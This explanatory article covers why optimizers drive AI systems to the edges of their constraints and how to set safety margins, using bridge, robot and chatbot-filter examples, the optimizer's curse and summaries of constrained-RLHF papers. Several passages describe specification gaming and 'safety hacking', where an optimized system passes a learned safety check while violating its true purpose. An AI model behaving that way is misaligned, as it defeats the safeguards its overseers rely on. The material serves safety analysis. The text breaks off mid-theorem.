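# Why Optimization Pushes AI Systems to the Limits of Their Constraints, and How to Set Safety Margins

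## Optimizers, limits and margins

Optimization means choosing the available option that scores highest on some measure. An optimizer is whatever does the choosing, such as a dispatcher with a spreadsheet, a route planner, or a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a language model so that its answers earn better ratings. In practice, optimization nearly always has constraints, which are limits the chosen option must respect. A haulage firm wants the most cargo per trip, but its trucks must stay within the weight limits of the bridges they cross. A chatbot's developer wants helpful answers, but the chatbot must not help anyone make nerve gas.

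Textbooks write the problem like this:

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b

Here x is an option, f(x) is its score, g(x) is the amount it uses of whatever the constraint restricts, and b is the largest amount allowed. The options that satisfy all the constraints form the *feasible set*. A constraint is *active* when the chosen option meets it exactly, so that g(x) = b. *Optimization pressure* is a looser term for how hard a process searches for high scores. Researchers' measures of it include the number of options a system compares and how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

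The formula doesn't guarantee that b is in the right place or that g measures the right thing. A system that optimizes thoroughly tends to end up at its limits, where a small error in a limit leads to a violation. A less thorough system might never have come near that error. Engineers have long dealt with errors in limits by leaving a margin, but they calculated their margins for wind, traffic and rust, which don't seek out weak spots the way an optimizer can.

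### The true limit and the written limit

The load that would bring down an old road bridge is its *true limit*, which traffic must not exceed if people are to stay unharmed. Nobody knows this limit exactly, because the only conclusive test would destroy the bridge. An engineer inspects the bridge and estimates that it can carry 40 tonnes, and the county then posts a sign limiting each vehicle to 20 tonnes. The number on the sign is the *written limit*, which drivers have to obey in place of the true limit.

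AI systems have both kinds of limit too, and occasionally both are visible. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a robot arm has to keep its tip out of a forbidden disk. The true limit is that the distance from the tip to the disk's center must stay greater than the disk's radius. The written limit is a neural network that estimates the probability of a violation from an internal description of the scene. The researchers label a training example unsafe if the tip enters the disk at any point during the planned action, and the network learns to predict those labels. The two limits differ wherever the network predicts wrongly.

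Most of what people want from an AI system can't be described with such geometry. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that machine-learned models lack meaningful functional specifications, and that developers may not even be able to say what a correct output would be. No formula gives the distance between a chatbot's answer and harm, so developers define limits using whatever is available, often another learned model.

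### What limits on AI systems look like

Developers can build a limit into training as a cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that standard method, people compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model rates highly. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks were used to train a cost model C, whose output is meant to be above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

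What Dai and colleagues wanted was the highest average reward with C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. That is hard to ensure by reinforcement learning, so they settled for an average:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E is the average over prompts and answers, and d is a number the developer can adjust. Setting d above zero forces the average cost to be at least d below zero, so d works as a margin. Training keeps updating a multiplier on the cost, which raises the penalty for harm when the model is over the limit and lowers it when the model is under. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small language model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training than before.

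The written limit differs from the true one in two ways: it uses a model's prediction of human labels in place of harm, and it constrains the average across answers rather than each answer. A chatbot can therefore satisfy it with many bland replies that offset a few dangerous ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also came with no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even the average. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the learned cost supplies both the penalty in each training step and the targets for the network that predicts future cost, so no other term in the update corrects the learned cost when it is wrong.

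Developers can also apply a limit after training, when the system answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a blunter method, a filter that picks among candidate answers under a hard cap on their estimated risk, with a safe fallback answer in reserve. The AI developer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "classifier guards", models that screen for dangerous content, among the company's protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons. A filter's written limit is a cutoff on a risk score, which stands in for the true limit on what somebody could do with the answer.

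Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, get many of their limits in plain words. Some are in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's request, and others are in a longer document called a model specification. Signatories of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for providers of the most advanced models, commit to reporting both, including the principles a model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. An instruction such as "do not change files outside the project folder" has no number in it, so nobody can measure how close an action came to breaking it. Any margin it has comes from broad wording, as when a developer puts a whole folder off limits to protect one file in it.

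The last kind of limit, a capability threshold, applies to companies. It is a level of AI ability at which a developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would count it as met if, for example, it observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. By its definition, if a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 81. But Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed.

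The distance to a threshold of this kind is partly measured in time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and Google may adjust them if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" too thin. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic went further than an alert and declared the research threshold met because of what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

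### Margin, safety factor and two kinds of uncertainty

A *margin* is the distance that someone deliberately keeps between the written limit and the best estimate of the true limit. On the bridge it is 40 − 20 = 20 tonnes. The *safety factor* expresses the same precaution as a ratio, estimated capacity over permitted load, and comes to 40/20 = 2. (Engineers also use "margin of safety" for a ratio, the safety factor minus one. For AI limits the plain distance is usually easier to work with.)

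The 20 tonnes have to cover two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is variation that remains however much one knows. Traffic and weather vary, and two heavy trucks may meet in the middle of the span on a windy day. However long the engineer studies the road, tomorrow's load will still be a matter of chance. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of information. The steel has a definite strength, including the effect of any corrosion, but the engineer doesn't know exactly what it is. Drilling out a sample and testing it would help.

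A language model that picks its words partly at random can give a harmless answer to a question one time and a harmful answer the next. This uncertainty is aleatory. If a cost model rates some type of harmful answer as harmless and the developer doesn't know about the flaw, the developer's uncertainty is epistemic. The cost model gives the same wrong rating each time, so a process that tries enough answers can find the flaw and return to it repeatedly.

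A wider margin also makes a system less likely to cross the true limit, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the system does cross it. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve may do more good than thicker walls because it lets gas out before the pressure gets that high.

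### An example in numbers

Suppose an AI system's score rises steadily with some quantity x, such as the speed of a warehouse robot in arbitrary units. Harm begins when x exceeds a true limit T. The engineers' best estimate of T is 100, and their error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. They can therefore be about 68 percent confident that T lies between 90 and 110, and about 95 percent confident that it lies between 80 and 120. This uncertainty is all epistemic, because T is a single number that the engineers don't know.

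They now choose a written limit w. The margin is 100 − w and the safety factor is 100/w. Because the score rises all the way, an optimizer that obeys the written limit ends up at x = w, and the probability that it has gone past the true limit is

P(T < w) = Φ((w − 100)/10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the engineers write down their best estimate, w = 100, the probability is one half. At w = 80, with a margin of 20 and a safety factor of 1.25, it is about 2.3 percent.

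The "one half" here describes the engineers' uncertainty about where T lies, not the share of runs that exceed the limit. If T is 93, a robot that always moves at 100 is over the limit on every run, and if T is 104, it never is. Repeating the run does not spread the risk, because T is the same each time.

A robot that is not trying to go fast is much less likely to exceed T under the same written limit of 100. Its speed depends on what it is carrying, and varies around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that a given run goes above T is about 0.2 percent. The optimizer's risk is about two hundred times as high, even though the engineers know just as much about T and have written the same rule in both cases. Most of the slower robot's safety came from the unwritten gap between its usual speed and the limit, which the optimizer closes.

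### Reaching a limit, exploiting it and crossing it

People who worry about AI systems and their limits often have quite different behaviors in mind, which the bridge example can help distinguish. A haulier who loads each truck to exactly 20 tonnes is *going right up to the limit*. A second haulier notices that the sign restricts only single vehicles and sends three 20-tonne trucks across nose to tail. Every driver obeys the sign, but the bridge has to hold 60 tonnes. This is *exploiting the gap* between the written limit and the true one. A third haulier reads the sign and still drives a 30-tonne truck over at night, which is *knowingly crossing* the written limit.

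Many designers want a system to go right up to its limit, and doing so is not misconduct. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers the usual problem of maximizing reward while keeping cost at or below a budget d. It proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward would break the budget, then every best permitted policy uses the whole budget. The paper's training method pushes cost down when the system is over budget and *up* when it is under. That makes sense if d is a reliable limit, because unused budget can mean forgone reward. If d is a best guess at where harm begins, the method steers toward the w = 100 case above. Small errors also matter more at the edge. *Safety Game* proves that when two options at the risk cap score almost equally well, tiny changes in the estimates or in the cap can switch the choice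 between them or trigger the fallback.

An optimizer can exploit a rule only when what the rule measures differs from what it is for. In the robot example, the written limit might apply to a speedometer reading, and the search might find a way of moving that registers as 95 while the real speed is 130. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system satisfies the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. They call it *safety hacking* when the rule is a learned safety test and the system selects an option that passes the test but violates the true safety criterion. Neither term implies a motive, since a training procedure that compares scores and keeps the higher one can do both.

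It is hard to show that an agent knowingly broke a rule. An agent that doesn't follow an instruction may have lost track of it in a long task, or read it differently from the person who wrote it. An observer needs some sign that the agent knew the rule applied to what it was doing, such as written reasoning that mentions the rule just before the agent breaks it.

How much a margin helps depends on the case. If a system stops at the written limit, one can calculate the margin's effect, as with the 2.3 percent above. A margin protects against exploitation only if it is larger than the error being exploited. A margin of 20 absorbs a speedometer error of 15 but not one of 35, and larger errors let the search reach higher speeds. If a system disregards the rule, lowering w from 100 to 80 helps only to the extent that the system still stays roughly near w, like drivers who always go a little over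 the speed limit. Beyond that, the remedies are enforcement and supervision.

Regulators have already asked for safety margins without settling how large they should be. Under the code of practice, companies apply a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission lists what the margin has to take into account, including improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to show everything a model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. The margin's size should be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the engineer still has to choose w, the distance between the estimated limit and the stricter written one, for a system that is searching for the highest score it can get.

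## Why the best permitted option usually lies at a limit

A haulier is loading a truck that can carry 4 tonnes. Copper pays 3 per tonne and timber pays 2, and the yard has only 3 tonnes of copper. With x tonnes of copper and y tonnes of timber, the haulier's problem is

maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3

where neither amount can be negative. This is a *linear program*, which means that the score and the limits are all straight-line functions of the amounts to be chosen. The best load is 3 tonnes of copper and 1 of timber, which pays 11. Both limits are active, since the truck is full and the yard has no copper left.

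The best load had to reach at least one of the two limits. If there were still space on the truck and copper in the yard, the haulier could add a little more copper and earn more. The same reasoning applies to any smooth score. If an option is inside all the limits and the score rises in some direction, a small step in that direction breaks no rule and gives a better option. So an option inside all the limits can be the best only if the score is flat there and no small change would raise it.

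### The price of a limit

If the truck could carry 5 tonnes, the haulier would add a tonne of timber and earn 13, a gain of 2. If the yard had a fourth tonne of copper, the haulier would load it instead of the timber, for a gain of 1. Each gain is the *shadow price* of a limit, the amount by which the best score would rise if that limit were one unit looser. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name with the example of a firm that makes several goods, where the shadow price of an input is what a little more of it would be worth to the firm.

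The prices also prove that no load can pay more than 11. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 2(x + y) + x ≤ 8 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The general version of this reasoning is the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, named after three mathematicians. To maximize f(x) with several limits g_i(x) ≤ b_i, give each limit a price λ_i. Under mild technical assumptions, the best option x satisfies

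- ∇f(x) = Σ λ_i ∇g_i(x)
- g_i(x) ≤ b_i
- λ_i ≥ 0
- λ_i (b_i − g_i(x)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for a function's slope in each direction. The first line therefore means that the score gained from a small change equals the value, at the given prices, of the limits it uses up. One more tonne of copper adds 3 to the score and uses truck space worth 2 and copper stock worth 1. One more tonne of timber adds 2 and uses truck space worth 2. The second line requires the option to respect the limits, and the third rules out negative prices.

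The last line, which says that a limit with room to spare has a price of zero, is called *complementary slackness*. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* derives it from strong duality, which means that the lowest ceiling that prices can give (11 for the truck) equals the best achievable score. If a limit with a positive price had room to spare, the score would fall short of that ceiling.

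Complementary slackness implies that a margin costs nothing if it fits within a constraint's slack. Suppose the yard holds 2 tonnes of timber. The haulier uses only 1, so keeping half a tonne in reserve costs nothing. The truck's capacity is fully used, so a half-tonne margin there lowers the pay from 11 to 10. Once the permitted total is below 3 tonnes, the haulier has to leave copper behind, and each further tonne of margin costs 3 instead of 2.

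The shadow price is therefore an ongoing reward for using up margin. If a scale reads half a tonne too low, the haulier gains 1 on every trip. In training, nobody has to notice such an error for the model to exploit it, because any change to the model that uses the extra room scores higher and the training procedure reinforces it.

### Why a best estimate fails half the time

The warehouse robot ends up exactly at its written limit because of complementary slackness, the rule that an optimal solution reaches any limit with a positive Lagrange multiplier. The slope of the robot's score is never zero, so its limit has a positive multiplier. If the written limit is set at 100, the engineers' best estimate of the true limit T, the robot exceeds T with probability one half.

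This result does not depend on the standard deviation. If the engineers measured ten times as precisely, reducing it from 10 to 1, the probability would still be one half, although a robot over the limit would exceed it by an average of 0.8 instead of 8. Better measurement makes violations rarer only if the engineers also keep a margin. With a standard deviation of 1, a written limit of 98 gives the same 2.3 percent risk as a limit of 80 did with a standard deviation of 10.

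(The one half assumes that the best estimate is the median, with as much probability above it as below. If the engineers' uncertainty is lopsided and they write down the average, the figure will be somewhat different.)

The risk of exceeding at least one true limit grows with the number of active limits. Suppose the engineers' estimate of each limit is equally likely to be too strict or too loose, and their errors are independent. A system operating at two such estimates has a one in four chance of respecting both true limits. With ten limits, the chance of respecting them all is about 0.1 percent.

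Structural and aerospace engineers are familiar with this problem. In *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization*, Agarwal, Gano and colleagues warn that optimizing a design without accounting for uncertainty often pushes it to its limits and leaves little room for error. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) describes reliability-based design as a way to move the design back from those limits.

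*Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) describes the design of a pair of telecommunication satellites. The engineers first found the best design while ignoring uncertainty, then estimated that it would exceed the active limit on orbit-raising time in 50.45 percent of cases and the one on electric propellant in 50.30 percent. Both quantities had standard deviations of less than 1.5 percent of their averages, so even small uncertainties made the design about as likely to break each limit as to meet it.

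### A chatbot that spends its whole risk budget

The filter in *Safety Game* chooses among a chatbot's candidate answers. Each candidate i has a score M_i for how much more helpful it is than a safe fallback answer, and a score Δ_i for how much riskier it is. The fallback scores zero on both. The filter may also randomize, giving answer i with probability π_i, and it solves a linear program for each prompt:

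maximize Σ π_i M_i subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T

where T is the risk budget. The paper proves that every optimal mix spends the whole budget if two conditions hold. At least one candidate must be both more helpful and riskier than the fallback, and the mix that would be best without a cap must break the cap.

Suppose a detailed answer has helpfulness M = 4 and risk Δ = 2, a cautious one has M = 1 and Δ = 0, and average risk is capped at T = 1. The filter would always give the detailed answer if there were no cap. Under the cap, the best mix gives each answer half the time, for an average helpfulness of 2.5 and an average risk of 1, exactly at the cap.

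The proof assumes that some optimal mix has risk budget left over. Moving a little probability from the fallback to the riskier, more helpful answer would then raise helpfulness and keep risk within the cap, so the original mix wasn't optimal. The printed proof has a gap, because a mix that never uses the fallback has no probability there to move. For example, a filter might always give the cautious answer. Blending in a little of the mix that would be best without the cap closes the gap, since this also raises helpfulness and a small enough amount keeps risk within the cap. The repaired proof needs only the second condition.

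How much harm the filter does then depends heavily on T. In one experiment, it chose among 16 existing answers to each of 440 unsafe requests, using risk scores from a separate safety model, Llama-Guard. Across the 12 budgets tested, each increase in T raised the probability of choosing an answer that people had labeled as unsafe compliance, from 0.9 percent at T = −10 to 72.5 percent at T = 5. The probability was already 39.7 percent at T = 0, which is supposed to allow no more risk than the fallback carries. Errors in the written limit probably explain much of this, since Llama-Guard had missed 903 of the 2,139 answers that people considered unsafe.

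The filter will use the whole risk budget, so the budget has to be lowered beforehand to allow for errors in the risk scores. *Safety Game* proves that if no risk score is off by more than ε, a budget of T − 2ε keeps the true risk within T. The margin is 2ε because the scores of the candidate and the fallback can both be wrong. In the example with two answers, the shadow price of risk is 1.5, so this margin would reduce helpfulness by 3ε.

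When the most helpful answer is already within the cap, the cap doesn't change which answer is chosen, and the theorem doesn't apply. On 50 ordinary requests, such as writing and coding tasks, the filter did about as well against reference answers as a selector that ignored risk.

### What happens to things the score leaves out

An optimizer also runs into limits that nobody wrote down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that

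- the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute
- every attribute uses up a shared resource, so that at some point more of one means less of another
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall
- the robot's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute that it mentions, and ignores the rest
- the robot keeps optimizing until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

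If the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. These attributes use resources but add nothing to the score, so while one is above its floor, the robot can lower it slightly, put the freed resource into an attribute that counts, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to their minimums. If those minimums are zero, the total is about 14. In the paper's simulation, true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell for every pair of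 attributes the objective could include.

Optimizing the correct objective also leads to a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that at the person's own optimum, the resource is fully used and each attribute brings the same extra utility per unit of resource. That common value is the resource's shadow price. Using everything available therefore doesn't show that the objective is bad. A bad objective does harm because it leads to the wrong point on the limit.

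The paper's main theorem depends on a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete objective, optimization can push true utility below any given level, provided that some attribute the objective omits has a low enough floor.

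*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) objects that the model covers only objectives that omit attributes. An objective could instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or track something merely correlated with what people want. Neth still considers omission worth studying, because many valuable things are hard to measure, and spends more effort on the compactness condition. In one example, happiness x and beauty y are worth x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. A system that maximizes only x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. That is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), but a small gain if it began at (2, 2), because y can't fall below zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't tell us whether optimization will leave people worse off. The condition also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although optimization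 can fail in the same way with those functions.

Under Neth's replacement condition, full optimization makes things worse than they are now if some unmentioned attribute is currently above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. This claim is more modest than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and easier to check in a particular case.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines objectives that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. It considers states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If one of these states is terrible by human standards, some objective of this type leads a strong enough optimizer to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction still sacrifices satisfaction completely.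 The paper shows only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

Neth's example suggests that the effect of wrong weights depends heavily on the shape of the limit. If the system weighs happiness three times as heavily as beauty, it ends at about (3.9, 2.3) and loses only 6 percent of the best total. The weights have to be wrong by a factor of 19 before beauty falls to zero. Along a straight limit, the choice changes abruptly. A haulier who thinks copper pays 2.1 still chooses the best load, but one who thinks it pays 1.9 fills the truck with timber and earns 8 instead of 11.

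Small mistakes in the reward can also be serious when a task has stages. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a three-state example, that even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state can make the best policy stay there instead of going on to the real goal.

### When the best option lies inside the limits

An optimizer stops before a limit only if its score stops rising first. Diminishing returns aren't enough, because a score that rises ever more slowly is still rising. Suppose that running the robot at speed x adds x to its score but causes wear that subtracts x²/160. The net score peaks at x = 80, so the robot stops there even though the written limit is 100. If better bearings reduce the amount subtracted to x²/240, the peak moves to 120, beyond the limit, and the robot goes to 100 again. The shadow price is now only about 0.17, compared with 1 without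 any wear, so there is less to gain from an error in the limit.

Developers can design the score to peak before the limit. *Safety Game* includes a variant in which a smooth penalty starts to rise before risk reaches the cap, so a slightly safer mix may score better than one at the cap. But the penalty levels off above the cap, and a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh it.

A common method in training language models is to penalize departures from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before that stage of training. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p(x) is the probability that the reference policy picks option x, the best policy under this penalty picks it with a probability proportional to

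p(x) · e^(k f(x))

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as a model of an optimizer with power k. For any finite k, every option that the reference policy might pick keeps some probability, so the system doesn't put everything on the highest score.

Suppose the robot has no written limit and is restrained only by this penalty. Its reference behavior is the slower robot from before, with speeds around 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Under the formula, the standard deviation stays the same and the average speed becomes 60 + 100k. At k = 0.2 the average is 80, and the chance of exceeding the true limit on a given run is about 8 percent. At k = 0.4 the chance is 50 percent, and at k = 0.6 it is about 92 percent. The penalty keeps a distance from the true limit, but that distance depends on k, and a developer who picks k for good performance may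 never have compared it with T.

A *satisficing* goal asks only for a result that is good enough. If the robot's task is to move at 70 or faster, every speed from 70 to 100 counts as success and the limit's price is zero. But nothing in the goal favors 70 over 100 either, so the designer needs a second rule, such as choosing the slowest speed that will do. Uncertainty can also turn the goal back into maximization. If the actual speed varies around the chosen one with a standard deviation of 10, choosing 70 succeeds half the time, 90 succeeds 97.7 percent of the time and 100 succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. A robot that wants to be as sure as possible of success goes to the limit. (Cross and colleagues favor another design, the quantilizer, which picks from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best.)

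### Akin's law

An engineering rule of thumb seems to contradict most of this section. *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* collects advice first written for a senior design class, much of it learned from Akin's own mistakes. The eighth law says that natural optima are almost always somewhere in the middle, and that engineers should "distrust assertions that the optimum is at an extreme point."

Cook (2015) contrasts the title claim of *Natural optima occur in the middle* with linear programming, where the optimum is always at a corner. Cook explains that many things are roughly linear in the middle of their range but not at the extremes, so an answer at an extreme may mean that the model is unrealistic there. One reader of the post quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to choose gears from the middle of the catalog, because the largest have so many teeth that they are hard to make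 and the smallest break easily. As a counterpoint, another reader cites Akin's thirteenth law, under which there is no justification for making a design better than its requirements. A designer who follows this law will meet many requirements exactly, which makes them active constraints.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender fits both views. Its true optimum is extreme in using all of the resource, but in the middle in dividing it evenly among the four attributes. Optimizing the faulty objective also uses all of the resource, but leaves two attributes at their minimum values. Akin's law is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will use up a budget. It is more useful for spotting a faulty objective, because a solution that gives nothing to something people value suggests that the objective omits it.

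The law also fits the robot once the score includes harm. If the written limit stays at 100 and crossing the true limit lowers the score by as much as losing 100 units of speed, the robot should maximize x − 100 · Φ((x − 100)/10), and its best speed is about 83. If crossing lowers the score by ten times as much, the best speed is about 73. The best speed falls below the written limit because the risk of harm grows gradually as the robot approaches 100. A written limit replaces that gradual growth with a single step, so a robot scored only on speed and the written limit gains nothing by slowing down before it.

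## Why search finds the errors in a constraint

The warehouse robot's limit had the same error however the robot moved, but a learned limit usually has a different error for each option. A safety model may rate one chatbot answer as slightly more dangerous than it is and the next as slightly less. Such errors can do harm even if they average out to zero, because an optimizer favors options whose errors make them look safer than they are. The more options it compares, the larger the error it is likely to find.

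### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth zero. Its estimates of their value are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average.

This example comes from the 2006 paper in which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints it and derives the average of the highest of n estimates:

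∫ v · n F(v)^(n−1) f(v) dv

Here f is the bell curve for one estimate and F(v) is the probability that an estimate falls below v. The formula gives these values:

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The overestimate never stops growing, but with normal errors it grows slowly. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles it.

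The curse doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the projects being equally good. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's, and its true value is no higher. The company therefore overestimates the chosen project by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Its overestimate of the best one averages zero, so its overestimate of the chosen one averages at least zero.

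The expected disappointment is largest when the projects are equally good. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54, and the company picks the best project 73 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that traced the figure to a faulty simulation. As the options become easier to tell apart, the curse therefore fades more slowly than they first thought.

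The winner's curse is a closely related problem in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites some well-known cases. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, bidders made some profit in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven.

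The curse affects AI developers when they test many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates its size for an optimizer that makes 20 comparisons on the same 50 math problems. Even if no candidate were better than the starting version, the highest-scoring one would typically appear about 6 percentage points better.

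In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse doesn't make the decision a bad one. The project with the highest estimate may still be the best choice, even if the company expects too much from it. The same optimism can be dangerous when options must stay within a limit, because we then use the estimate to decide whether an option is acceptable at all.

### The most underestimated danger wins

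Suppose a learned model now rates the danger of each movement the robot could make, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Harm begins above 100, and the engineers set the written limit at 80. A movement with a true danger just over 100 passes only if the model underestimates it by 20 or more, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. If the robot's planner considers 10 such movements, the chance that at least one passes is 21 percent. With 100 movements it is 90 percent, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100 percent. If the more dangerous movements are also faster, the planner will choose one of those that passed. A margin of two standard deviations is therefore too small for a search, even though it is adequate for one movement.

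Having the planner choose the movement with the lowest danger rating doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 movements are equally dangerous, the one with the lowest rating is the one whose danger the model underestimates most, by about 32 units on average.

A pass/fail test selects for errors even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes an AI system worse by an amount e, when the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The measurement is right on average, but the developer accepts the change only if it looks like an improvement, and in those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average. Similarly, a movement that exceeds a limit by one standard deviation of the measurement error passes about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, it appears on average to be about half a standard deviation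 inside the limit.

These calculations assume that the options' errors are independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's rating is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. Candidates from an AI optimizer often resemble each other, so a search through 1,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent comparisons. That reduces the optimizer's curse, but an error that every option shares can still be large. The robot with a single unknown T had a one in two chance of exceeding it, no matter how few options it compared.

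### What the Bayesian correction needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate with some skepticism before choosing. An analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. If everything is normally distributed, the corrected value is

m + (V − m) · s²/(s² + σ²)

where V is the estimate, σ is the standard deviation of its error, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the true values. The noisier the estimates, the closer the corrected value is to the average.

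Suppose the true dangers of the robot's movements average 110 with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's error also has a standard deviation of 10. A movement rated at 80 then has a corrected danger of 95 and about a 24 percent chance of really exceeding 100. An estimate based only on the size of the model's errors would be 2.3 percent. The 24 percent is the same whether the planner compared ten movements or a million, because the correction already allows for the fact that most movements rated this low are underestimated.

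When all estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction lowers expectations without changing which option ranks first. It can still change whether an option's estimate falls within a limit, as it would here if the engineers had set the written limit at 90. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the ranking. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled exactly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels have random errors of up to about 20 either way. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

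The correction works only if the analyst knows how large the errors are and how the true values vary. Ben-Haim objects that it's unclear where these distributions should come from. Gelman favors a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of the true values from the options themselves. That works well for typical options, but a search ends up among unusual ones, of which the analyst has few examples. The prior also has to reflect whatever else the optimizer selects for. If fast movements tend to be dangerous and the planner prefers fast ones, a prior based on all movements will underestimate the danger of the one the planner chooses.

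### Safety hacking

A common way to run a language model is to draw N answers, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. If the safety model rejects them all, the system gives no answer. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the errors of the two models combine. *Contamination* happens when the safety model accepts some unsafe answers. *Amplification* happens when the reward model scores those answers highly, so the system returns them out of proportion to their small number.

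For any score t, let A(t) be the probability that a randomly drawn answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer that passes. The main theorem concerns a cutoff t_N that can change as N grows. If some choice of cutoffs gives

N · A(t_N) → 0 and N · B(t_N) → ∞

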